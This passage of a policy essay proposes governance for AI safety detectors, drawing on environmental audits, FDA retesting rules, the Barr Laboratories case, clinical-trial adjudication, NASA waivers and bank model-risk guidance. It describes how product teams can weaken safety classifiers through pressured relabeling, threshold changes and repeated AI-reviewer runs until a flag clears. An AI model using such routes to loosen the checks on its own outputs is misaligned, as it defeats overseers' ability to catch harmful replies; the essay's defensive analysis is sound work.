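The same could easily happen at an AI company. It can change a reporting line once for little money, while rechecking labels costs money every month and tends to produce bad news. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, the rechecks are the most important part to keep. They are also harder for labels than for wastewater, because a second reviewer may simply disagree with the first.

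### When the customer chooses the inspector

Studies of vehicle inspection show similar pressure even without bribes. In California, drivers chose which private garage tested their car's emissions. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages with high failure rates also attracted fewer customers overall.

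Competition appears to make this worse. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) followed inspectors who worked at more than one facility and found that they adjusted their pass rates toward each facility's norm. These studies are observational, but they fit the Gujarat result that the same audit firms reported differently under different rules.

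A company recreates this market if it lets each product group choose among several detectors or AI reviewers. Even if no one asks for leniency, product groups will drop the detectors that annoy their users, and suppliers will notice which detectors the groups keep. A company can still use several suppliers, as long as the risk officer assigns them to the product groups.

### Weaker evidence on fees and rotation

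Research on accountants gives less support to the rest of the auditing rules. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors relatively more for services other than auditing were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the result for earnings adjustments depended on how researchers measured them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

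Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for financial system design or internal audit, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor knew them better. All of these studies compare companies that chose their own arrangements, so they can't rule out an effect, but they suggest that any effect is smaller or less regular than one would expect from the Enron case.

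The findings on rotation also conflict. In Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might fail. In the United States, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, when the firm knew the client least. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that under compulsory partner rotation in China, auditors required more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Partners apparently take more care when they know a successor will soon read the files.

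Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of mandatory auditor rotation in the United States, but Congress only ordered a study of rotating whole firms. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent the false reports. For detector owners, regular rotation probably helps less than the other rules. Many AI engineers change jobs within five years anyway, and a new reviewer needs time to learn which biology questions are dangerous. The Chinese result suggests that having someone new read a reviewer's past decisions on a known date would be an easier substitute.

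### Bias that people don't notice

The auditors in Gujarat who reported readings they had never taken must have known what they were doing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most bias among accountants is unintentional. An auditor who depends on a client gives more weight to the client's arguments and sincerely reaches a favorable view. Each small concession then makes the next one seem reasonable.

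In a later experiment, reported in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to estimate the value of a company while acting as auditors for its buyer or seller. Participants' estimates were biased toward the side they served, even when they gave them privately and were rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their own biased figures. The laboratory task was very different from a career in auditing, but participants also had far less reason to favor their side than real auditors have.

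If this is right, threats and ethics training will do little, because people can't resist a bias they don't know they have. It also helps if people form a view before they face the conflict. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants negotiate a lawsuit settlement. When participants learned their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward.

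Unconscious bias matters more for detector labels than for pollution readings, because labeling cases near the boundary takes so much judgment. An engineer who wants the launch to go ahead will see the student's botulinum question as a little more harmless than she would have a month earlier, so she can mislabel it without lying. The Gujarat study is evidence that changing incentives can stop people from making up numbers, but it is weaker evidence on whether paying for accuracy would correct a sincere misjudgment.

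### The objection that independent owners will flag too much

The measures described so far make the detector owners harder to pressure, which is a problem if they are wrong. They answer mainly for missed violations, so if no one can dismiss or outbid them, they have a strong incentive to lower the detector's threshold until nothing gets through.

The objection is sound, and over-flagging can also damage safety. Executives who lose patience with false alarms may work around the detector, as Uber did when it made its self-driving car wait a second before braking. Protected owners therefore need a limit on how much they can flag or a penalty for flagging too much.

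One response is to pay the owners for accuracy on cases that someone else audits, as in Gujarat's second year. This fails badly if accuracy means the share of exchanges the detector judges correctly, as the table shows for the earlier example of a million exchanges a day with 100 real violations. The last two columns count each missed violation as 50 or 500 false positives.

| Detector | Missed violations | False positives | Judged correctly | Cost if a miss counts as 50 | Cost if a miss counts as 500 |
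|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 100 | 0 | 99.99% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Current threshold | 10 | 1,000 | 99.90% | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Lower threshold | 5 | 2,000 | 99.80% | 2,250 | 4,500 |

Paying the detector's owners for simple accuracy would reward them most for switching it off. If errors are weighted, the best choice depends on how bad a missed violation is judged to be, so someone outside both teams has to set the weights before anyone calculates a bonus.

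Misses are also hard to measure. In this example, auditors reading random unflagged exchanges would find about one missed violation per 100,000. They would have to rely on test cases with known answers or concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers also disagree so often about borderline cases that a bonus could depend on who did the audit, and owners might learn to predict the auditors' opinions instead of improving the detector.

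The other reply is to cap false positives. Someone outside both teams, such as the risk officer, sets the maximum share of harmless exchanges the detector may flag, and the owners catch as many violations as they can within that limit. With a cap of 0.1%, the current detector just meets the limit and the lower threshold would exceed it, so the owners can catch more violations only by building a better detector.

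A cap on false positives is also much easier to check, because auditors can estimate their number by reading a few hundred flags. It limits an error that owners tend to neglect, and relies on owners' own motives to reduce missed detections, which are hard to measure.

A single cap would forbid the lower threshold even for requests about pathogens, where it is probably worthwhile. An average can also hide a detector that blocks nearly all school biology, as Fable 5's did in one user's test. Caps should therefore differ by subject and by the severity of the harm. The labels used for the measurement must also come from people outside the shipping team, because wrong "harmless" labels would raise the threshold, as in the mammogram study.

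For most detectors, a cap looks like the better main rule. Paying auditors for accuracy could supplement it where they have enough cases with reliable answers, but the evidence for this is one unrandomized comparison among pollution auditors, who could measure a physical quantity.

### Internal and outside auditors for AI companies

Someone has to check that a company follows these rules, and several authors have proposed bringing professional auditors into AI companies. Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. A detector engineer could then report pressure to relabel cases without going through the executive who applied it. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the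 auditors can recognize a bad practice.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what internal auditors might examine. Testing whether classifiers reliably block harmful outputs gives the most direct evidence about a model, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Audits of governance, such as who can approve or override a decision, are cheaper and stay valid longer. Governance audits can check most of the rules in this section. For example, an auditor without specialist technical knowledge can read an employment contract to see whether it ties a bonus to the launch date.

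Checking the labels does require that knowledge, and Gomez and colleagues discuss where a company can find it. Its own auditors are less likely than an outside firm to leak dangerous or valuable information, but they may also be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them can see.

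*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits, much of it borrowed from finance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to AI companies. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors. Audit findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. Under that rule, retraining a detector on new labels should end any assurance about the old version.

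As in Gujarat before the reform, outside assessors of AI companies depend on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies take part in these assessments voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. Assessors need the companies' goodwill to get access to future models, so they may soften a finding even if no one asks them to. This applies even to assessors who take no money from the company, because it can still withdraw access.

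They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence about which works. An insurer would want an accurate estimate of the risk, but it would pay for disasters and gain little from a useful answer to a nurse, so it might favor too much flagging, as detector owners do.

A levy combined with random assignment would be closest to the Gujarat design, but there are few auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized organizations and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and auditors would probably need that time to learn an AI company's detectors. A company could start smaller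 by having its board committee choose the outside auditor, fix the fee in advance and guarantee access for several years whatever the auditor finds.

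## Reviewing a disputed flag

Even reviewers with secure jobs and no stake in a launch can clear a real violation if the shipping team may resubmit the case as often as it likes. Drug manufacturers have a similar incentive to keep retesting, because a failed laboratory test can mean losing a whole batch of tablets, while another test costs very little. US regulators and a federal judge have worked out in some detail when a company may disregard the failure.

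### What a drug company must do with a failed test

*§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the online federal code of regulations (eCFR), requires every US drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit that can approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished drug. A production manager therefore can't release a batch that the unit has rejected. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality, and checks that production errors are fully investigated. The company must put these powers in writing and give the unit adequate laboratories. The rule does not cover who appoints or pays the unit's staff, so they may need the same protections as detector owners.

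A specification is the range that a test result must fall within, such as 90% to 110% of the amount of drug on the label. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, recommends how to handle results outside that range. The analyst keeps the test solutions and tells a supervisor. Without assuming a cause, the supervisor checks the calculations, the instruments and whether the analyst followed the method. If the check reveals a clear error, such as a spilled sample, the result of a retest replaces the failed one, but the company keeps the original data and records an explanation.

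If they find no error, the quality unit looks for a fault in production and may order retests of the same sample, often by a second analyst. The company must already have set the maximum number of retests in writing and can't change it in response to the results. FDA inspectors had found companies repeating a test until it passed and then dropping the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". FDA does not consider passing retests alone a scientific basis for invalidating a failed result. The quality unit must consider every result when it decides whether to release the batch.

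An unexplained failure doesn't always mean rejecting the batch, though. In one of FDA's examples, the first test result is 89.5% of the labeled amount, just under the 90% limit. Seven retests are all near 99%, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory. The unit might reasonably release this batch, with the failed result still on file.

The FDA also warns against averaging a failed result with its retests. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but their wide spread suggests that the test itself is unreliable. Averaging three reviewers' scores for a flag would likewise hide whether the reviewers roughly agreed or differed widely.

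### The Barr Laboratories case

The best-known ruling on retesting is *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, which Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey issued in February 1993. FDA inspectors had criticized Barr, a maker of generic drugs, in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then asked the court to restrict its products.

When a chemical test failed and Barr's laboratory found no cause, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average passed too. The government argued that the batch had to be rejected after a single failure the company couldn't explain, even if it came from one tablet in a million.

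Wolin rejected both positions. He called the government's rule extreme and allowed for scientific judgment, but he ruled that two passes out of three were not enough. If the lower limit was 90, for example, a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 needed more testing. He did not say how many passes would be enough. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six would not outweigh a failure but that seven out of eight might, which is the ratio in FDA's later example. Wolin also ruled that a company must decide in advance when it will stop retesting, and must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point.

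The government wanted Barr to recall 15 batches, and Judge Wolin ordered it to recall 12. One of the 12 was a batch of aspirin with codeine. Among the first ten tablets tested, one contained only 64.8% of the labeled codeine. Barr tested 50 more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered the recall because the product had a history of uneven mixing and Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. He let a batch of another drug stay on the market despite several failed tests, because Barr had investigated the failures thoroughly and found, among other things, that analysts had not followed the test protocol.

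Wolin also stopped sales of 24 products until Barr could show that its manufacturing process was reliable. He had little confidence in Barr's choice of an employee with no scientific training to sign off on investigations. According to the Pink Sheet trade press report *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED*, he later issued a consent order requiring Barr to tell FDA about every failed test on products it brought back.

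An AI company can copy most of this, but not the presumption that the first result is right. A laboratory test is usually accurate, while roughly eleven in twelve flags in the first example were false positives. Treating every raw flag like a failed test would leave thousands of harmless exchanges labeled as violations. The presumption makes more sense once a reviewer has read the exchange and recorded "violation". After that, a second reviewer's different opinion should not be enough to set the label aside. The company should do so only for an identified cause, such as the first reviewer having seen only half the conversation or used an outdated version of the rules.

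### Blind committees in clinical trials

Reviewing a disputed flag is more like classifying a medical event in a clinical trial than measuring the codeine in a tablet, because reviewers have to judge whether a reply is harmful. Doctors at each hospital report events such as strokes, and many trials send the files to an outside committee that classifies each event without knowing which treatment the patient received.

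Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) analyzed seven trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis, with 46,691 patients, in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*. Two experts reviewed each file independently. If they disagreed, the committee discussed the case, and the chair broke any remaining tie. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022) reviewed 12 studies of adjudication committees in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* also compared central reviewers' judgments with investigators', in a cancer trial.

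| Question | How often reviewers agreed with the hospital's doctors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cancer progress, and when? | 95% | *Value of central review* |
| Did the patient have a stroke? | 90% and 91% in two trials | Godolphin and colleagues |
| Did the patient die of cardiovascular disease? | 88% to 99% of reported cases | Wandel and colleagues |
| Was heart failure the reason for the hospital stay? | 62% to 88% of reported cases | Wandel and colleagues |
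| Did the treatment cause the harm? | 54% | Godolphin and colleagues |

Committees changed many labels but rarely changed a trial's result. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) found no difference, on average, in the estimated treatment effect across 47 trials. In the cancer trial, the two estimates were 0.39 and 0.40.

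This is weaker evidence against committees than it seems. A trial compares two groups of patients, so mistakes that are equally common in both mostly cancel out. In many trials, the hospital's doctors don't know who received which treatment either. Godolphin and colleagues simulated what happens when they do know. Mislabeling about 2% to 6% of patients in favor of one treatment was enough to change a trial's result. Random errors had to be far more common to change it, affecting almost 65% of the events in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients.

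Real trials also suggest that knowing the treatment biases judgment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies in which blind and unblinded assessors had judged the same trials, and found that the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were about 14% more favorable to the treatment. The bias seems to depend on how much judgment the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, an earlier review, found that blinding made almost no difference in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. In one study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios were 36% more favorable without blinding. However, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found only a slight difference between local and central reviewers on one outcome and none on another.

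A dispute over a flag resembles the unblinded trials. The person asking for a new label knows which answer helps the launch, so nearly all the errors would be in that direction. A trial compares two groups of patients, so mistakes that affect both can cancel out, but a detector learns from individual labels, where they can't. Blind review therefore probably matters more for disputed flags than it does in a typical trial.

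Committees make mistakes too. In one of the heart failure trials, PARAGON-HF, missing paperwork accounted for nearly 92% of the hospital stays that the committee declined to confirm. The trial's result was borderline with the committee's labels and nominally positive with the doctors'. In another trial, 36.4% of patients whose first reported stay the committee rejected later died, compared with 36.7% of those whose stay it confirmed. Wandel and colleagues point out that a hospital stay for any reason raises the risk of death, but some of the rejected cases were probably real heart failure. A reviewer of flags who lacks part of the conversation should likewise be able to answer "not enough information" rather than have to call the reply harmless.

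### A procedure for disputed flags

The following procedure combines blind review with the drug industry's limits on retesting. It needs a case manager who works for neither the shipping team nor the detector owners and never votes.

1. The case manager logs the dispute, the exchange, the existing label, the reason for the objection and the version of the labeling rules in force.
2. The case manager removes the existing label, the detector's score, any mention of the launch and the name of whoever raised the dispute. Relevant facts stay in the file, in neutral wording.
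3. The case manager mixes the disputed flags with flags nobody has disputed and with exchanges the detector did not flag.
4. Two reviewers judge each case without consulting each other. They can answer "violation", "harmless", "not enough information" or "the rules don't settle this".
5. Each reviewer names the rule that decides the case and the part of the exchange it applies to.
6. If one answers "violation" and the other "harmless", the case goes into a third reviewer's pile, with no sign that it is a tiebreak.
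7. The case manager records the result, the votes and the reasons beside the old label, which stays on file.
8. The case is then closed. Anyone who wants to reopen it must identify a specific error, such as a missing attachment.

Mixing disputed flags with other exchanges keeps reviewers from knowing which flags somebody wants cleared. A pile of 100 might contain 40 disputed flags, 40 undisputed ones and 20 unflagged exchanges. Most of the unflagged exchanges should have scores just below the threshold, because violations are very rare among those with lower scores. Including unflagged exchanges lets reviewers add violations as well as remove them.

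*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) shows why it matters whether reviewers see only flagged cases. If a detector misses 10% of violations and reviewers wrongly clear 5% of the violations it flags, the combined process misses 14.5%, which is the detector's 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%. Reviewing only flags removes false positives but can only add to the missed violations.

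Kahan and colleagues also found little benefit from using more than three reviewers. The number of reviewers matters less than how the company combines their answers. The table assumes that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real violations wrongly cleared | Harmless replies wrongly upheld |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, with a third for ties | 2.8% | 2.8% |
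| Clear only if both of two reviewers agree | 1% | 19% |

The tiebreak looks uncomfortably like Barr's two passes out of three, but here all three reviewers are blind and nobody set out to overturn the first one's answer. A flag that reviewers clear by two votes to one is still doubtful, so the file should show the split. For subjects like dangerous pathogens, a company could reasonably adopt the last rule in the table and accept more false positives. It should choose the rule for each subject before any disputes come in.

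Leaving the launch date out of the file does little good if the reviewers sit next to the launch team. Reviewers from outside the company, or at least from a distant part of it, are less likely to know what depends on their decision. The review also needs a deadline, because a team three weeks from launch can't wait months. Judge Wolin gave the drug maker Barr Laboratories 30 business days to investigate a failed test. If the deadline passes without a decision, the original label should stand, so that nobody gains by stalling.

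Fully reviewing every complaint would cost too much. Godolphin and colleagues report that committees in nine stroke trials cost an average of about £2,300 per corrected label. Flags should be cheaper to review than medical files, but an assistant with a thousand false positives a day would still overwhelm any panel. The company can fully review only disputes about severe harm, labels that will go into training or test data, and a random sample of the rest. The case manager should choose the cases, since the shipping team would naturally send its strongest ones.

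### One case from start to finish

Suppose the student who asked how botulinum toxin blocks a nerve then asks what makes the toxin lose its strength. The assistant explains the effect on nerves in two paragraphs and adds a third about heat and storage. The detector flags the exchange, and a reviewer labels it a violation. The shipping team objects that any microbiology textbook contains the same information.

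The labeling rules forbid practical help with "producing, preserving or spreading" a dangerous toxin, but they exempt explanations of how a toxin affects the body. The case manager logs the dispute, removes the team's name and the old label, and keeps the point about textbooks as a claim for reviewers to consider. The exchange goes into a batch with 99 others.

The first reviewer answers "harmless" and cites the exemption. The second answers "violation" because the third paragraph could help someone preserve the toxin. The third reviewer agrees with the second because the exemption covers effects on the body, not storage. The label remains "violation" by two votes to one, with all three reasons on file.

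If the case manager had found that the original reviewer never saw the assistant's reply, the company would have had a specific reason to set the first label aside. It would still have kept that label on record and sent the full exchange to the blind reviewers.

The shipping team may well be right that the reply is harmless. Public food safety advice also explains what heat does to the toxin. But the reviewers applied the rule as written, so the team's objection is to the rule itself.

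### Correcting a label or changing the rule

To correct a label, someone has to show that the reviewer misread the exchange or misapplied the rules. A person who accepts the reviewer's reading but finds the result too strict is asking for a different rule. Drug companies make the same distinction. A witness in the Barr case explained that a company whose minimum is 93 can't release a batch that measures 91. The company can ask its quality unit to approve a new specification, but it can't claim that the batch met the old one.

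The same argument often sounds reasonable in either role, so it helps to ask how many other labels it would change. The argument that the reviewer overlooked the second page affects one case, while the argument that textbook information is harmless could clear hundreds. If reviewers accept the second argument in a single dispute, they have in effect changed the rule without the risk officer's approval.

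The difference also matters when a company reports its progress. If the company exempts textbook information next month, the old flag on the student's exchange was still correct under the old rule, so the company shouldn't count it among the false positives that the new detector removed. Anthropic may have counted some flags of this kind in its 60% figure for Fable 5.1.

### When the rules don't settle the case

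Blind review keeps reviewers from favoring one side, but it doesn't give them a definition of "harmful". In the stroke trials, doctors and committees usually agreed on whether a patient had a stroke, which has a fairly clear medical definition. They agreed much less often when rating how likely it was, from "definitely" to "definitely not", that a treatment had caused a patient's illness. Cohen's kappa for those ratings was only 0.31, even with partial credit for near misses. The annotators in the Jev study agreed even less, with a kappa of 0.21.

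A tiebreak doesn't help much when the rules are vague. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to answer "violation" or "harmless". A panel of three will then clear the flag half the time, and its decision will look as authoritative as any other. If the shipping team can ask for a second panel after losing, its chance of success rises to 75%, and a third panel raises it to 88%. The limit on reopening cases therefore matters most when the rules are vaguest.

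Discussion might produce more agreement, but Kahan and colleagues warn that one dominant member can lead the rest of a group. The members then make the same mistakes, and the company gets little more than one person's opinion. It is safer to collect and record independent votes before any discussion.

Reviewers should be able to answer "the rules don't settle this". Such a case should go to the people who write the rules, and the old label should stay until they decide. Until then, the company can leave the case out of retraining or mark it as contested, much as Alibaba's Qwen Team marked borderline cases "controversial". The rule writers should have a deadline, because leaving out too many cases would remove the hard ones that the detector most needs to learn from.

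Some cases will stay contested even after the rules improve, because two careful people can agree on every fact about the student's exchange and still disagree about how much risk to accept for a useful answer. No review procedure can resolve that disagreement. The risk officer has to decide openly and write the decision into the rules so that reviewers apply it consistently.

### AI models as reviewers

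An AI reviewer can help when human reviewers are scarce. It can read thousands of flags in an hour, and it has no information about the launch unless someone includes it in the prompt. A company can also test it on cases with known answers before relying on it.

The main danger is that several AI reviewers may make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues simulated reviewers who were wrong 20% of the time and measured how often a trial would detect a real treatment effect. When the reviewers' answers were weakly correlated, going from one reviewer to three raised that chance from 40.1% to 55.9%. When they were strongly correlated, it rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Three runs of the same model are probably closer to the strongly correlated case. Different models can also share blind spots, as Jev and Llama Guard 3 did.

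A stronger model may still judge the hardest cases poorly. In the Jev study, gpt-5.6-sol caught only one of ten harmful replies that Jev had missed. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a second reviewer is supposed to catch cases like these.

AI reviewers also make it very easy to test into compliance, which means repeating a test until it gives the desired result. An engineer who dislikes an answer can reword the prompt, switch models or run the case again, and can describe each attempt as an improvement to the reviewer. The company should therefore fix the model, its version, the prompt and the number of runs before anyone submits a dispute, and keep every output. If the company later finds a better prompt, it should also rerun the undisputed cases, including those the old prompt cleared.

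For severe harms, the evidence supports a mixed panel of three reviewers, at most one of them an AI model. Kahan and colleagues found that combining one reviewer from the trial site with two from outside worked well across a range of conditions when nobody knew which kind was more accurate. They did not study AI, but the reasoning applies if people and models make different mistakes. Letting a model clear the easy flags and sending people only the rest would save more money, but people would still have to read a random sample of the cleared flags to check for wrong clearances.

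## Approving a change to the detector's boundary

A blind panel settles disputed flags one at a time, but a new labeling rule can affect thousands at once. In the worked example of an assistant with a million outputs, relabeling under pressure made the detector stop flagging 8,513 outputs, 533 of which were real violations. Each new label could have had a plausible reason, so to catch a mistake like this, someone with the power to refuse the change must review it as a whole before it takes effect.

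### Changes that need a signature

A company can move the detector's boundary in four ways. It can rewrite the labeling rules, replace the detector with a retrained one, change the threshold, or exempt some users, such as a virology laboratory whose questions the detector would otherwise block. A retrained detector needs signed approval even if the labeling rules haven't changed, because the choice of training examples also affects what it flags.

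The head of the detector team still decides when to retrain. A new version needs a signature when it replaces the old one, because it doesn't affect users before then. A change to what happens after the detector flags something, like Uber's one-second delay before braking, also needs a signature.

Exemptions are the easiest of these to overlook because each one is small. NASA's equivalent is a waiver, which lets a spacecraft fly although it doesn't meet a technical requirement. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch.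 NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The board was right to put the same authority in charge of waivers and definitions. Otherwise, a team that can't get a waiver may ask for a new definition under which it doesn't need one. Quality staff at Kennedy Space Center and the contractor United Space Alliance had been using a separate category, "processing debris", alongside the industry's standard term for stray objects that could damage a spacecraft. The board told them to return to the standard definition and drop any "statistically deceptive" alternatives. At an AI company, the risk officer should likewise approve both the exemptions and the definition of a violation.

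NASA struggled to carry out the recommendation. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) called it the biggest challenge facing Rex Geveden, the official in charge, although by then even the most junior employee needed at most two complaints to reach him. NASA first gave the authority to individual experts and paid them from a headquarters fund. In 2006 a new administrator moved it into the existing engineering departments, but the people who set technical safety requirements still didn't report to the managers responsible for budgets and launch dates. An AI company that reorganizes its own approval process should keep at least that separation.

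### The steps

1. Whoever wants the change writes a proposal. It gives the reason, the old and new rules or settings side by side, and the largest increase in missed violations that the company would accept.
2. Engineers run the old and new detectors on the same recent traffic and list every output on which they differ.
3. Blind reviewers judge a random sample of the newly unflagged cases.
4. Internal auditors run both detectors on the frozen test set and report the share caught for each kind of violation.
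5. Testers who did not build the detector try to evade both versions, spending the same effort on each.
6. The risk officer approves or refuses the change in writing, with reasons and a record of any objections.
7. The new detector takes over a small share of traffic, while the old one keeps scoring the same outputs without blocking anything.
8. If missed violations exceed the limit in the proposal, the company goes back to the old detector without waiting for a meeting.

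The risk officer has to agree to the limit on additional missed violations before anyone sees the results, because once people know that a change would add 60 per million, they can start to see 60 as acceptable.

The second step gives four groups of outputs. In the worked example, they look like this:

| | New detector flags it | New detector does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector flagged it | 3,267 | 8,513 |
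| Old detector did not | 0 | 988,220 |

A report that the flag rate fell from 1.18% to 0.33% leaves out most of this. In the example, the new detector adds no flags, but a real one usually would. If it dropped 3,000 correct flags and added 3,000 mistaken ones, the flag rate wouldn't change.

The third, fourth and fifth steps can each find violations that the others miss. A sample of ordinary traffic contains few attackers and may contain no examples of the rarest and worst requests. The frozen test set contains such examples, but only of kinds that someone has thought to include. Testers can find new kinds. They should also retry every bypass that worked on earlier versions, because retraining can undo an earlier fix.

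### Validation by people who did not build the detector

Banks use statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses, so they have long had to choose who checks those models. In its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), the Federal Reserve told banks that the people who validate a model should generally not build or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent party had to review their work critically and add its own checks. The Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence.

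A reviewer of a detector change has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch, lacks competence if they can't follow a question about toxins, and lacks influence if the shipping team can overrule them.

On April 17, 2026, the US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and describes it as the work of experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes. It also warns of conflicting incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. But the regulators now write that good validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management. They won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion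 in assets.

The regulators also left out generative AI, although the accounting firm KPMG reports that they plan to ask for information on it. Bank regulation is therefore weaker support for separate validators than it was a year ago.

The regulators make a fair point about rigor, because an independent validator who doesn't understand the model is useless. But an outsider can check who reports to whom much more easily than whether a review was rigorous, and most teams believe their own reviews are rigorous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety argument that developers write about their own system. The external reviewers found new problems in a published argument they described as unusually clear and thoughtful.

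Separation probably matters most where checking the change depends on judgment. The detector's engineers can run the old and new versions on the same traffic, since someone else can rerun the comparison to confirm the counts. But the engineers shouldn't judge the newly unflagged cases, because rerunning the comparison wouldn't show whether they had been too lenient or too strict.

### Should a company ban changes meant to reduce flags?

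Banks have detectors much like an AI company's. Their software raises alerts about possible money laundering. Investigators read the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the government. Every alert takes staff time, so a bank can save money by making the software less sensitive.

In December 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which regulates banks in the state, proposed a rule called Part 504 in *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*. The proposal would have forbidden banks from changing their systems "to avoid or minimize filing suspicious activity reports", or because they had too few people to review the alerts.

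Many institutions objected that the ban would stop them from using better technology to eliminate false alerts, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 2016 final rule dropped the ban, as Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016) explains. A bank that finds a serious weakness in its system must instead document the weakness and the planned repair, and keep the documents available for inspection.

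Much of the rest survived. NYDFS still requires banks to test their systems before and after deployment, and to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them. Banks must have procedures to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited", according to Justia's copy of the rule. They must also fund a system that meets the rule, so a shortage of investigators is still not a good reason for a weak one. Each year the board or senior officers must certify in writing that the bank complies.

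The banks' objection was sound. Any repair that removes false alerts also reduces the number of reports, so the ban could have covered good changes as well as bad ones. The ban also depended on motive, which is easy to disguise. A manager would learn to write "we are improving alert quality" instead of "we can't review this many alerts".

An AI company that banned changes meant to lower the flag rate would run into both problems. It can instead require a reason that someone can test, which rules out "Reduce flags to 0.4% before the launch." If the reason is "The detector wrongly flags questions about how toxins act on the body," reviewers can read some of those questions to find out whether it's true. They can then decide based on that evidence, whatever the motive for the change.

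### Sampling on both sides of the line

Money-laundering investigators test an alert threshold by examining customers on either side of it. Suppose a bank's software raises an alert when a customer sends more than $50,000 abroad in a month, and the bank is considering raising the threshold to $60,000. In above-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of customers who sent between $50,000 and $60,000. If none looks suspicious, the bank would miss little by raising the threshold. In below-the-line testing, they examine customers who sent slightly less than $50,000 and so triggered no alert. If many look suspicious, the current threshold is already too high.

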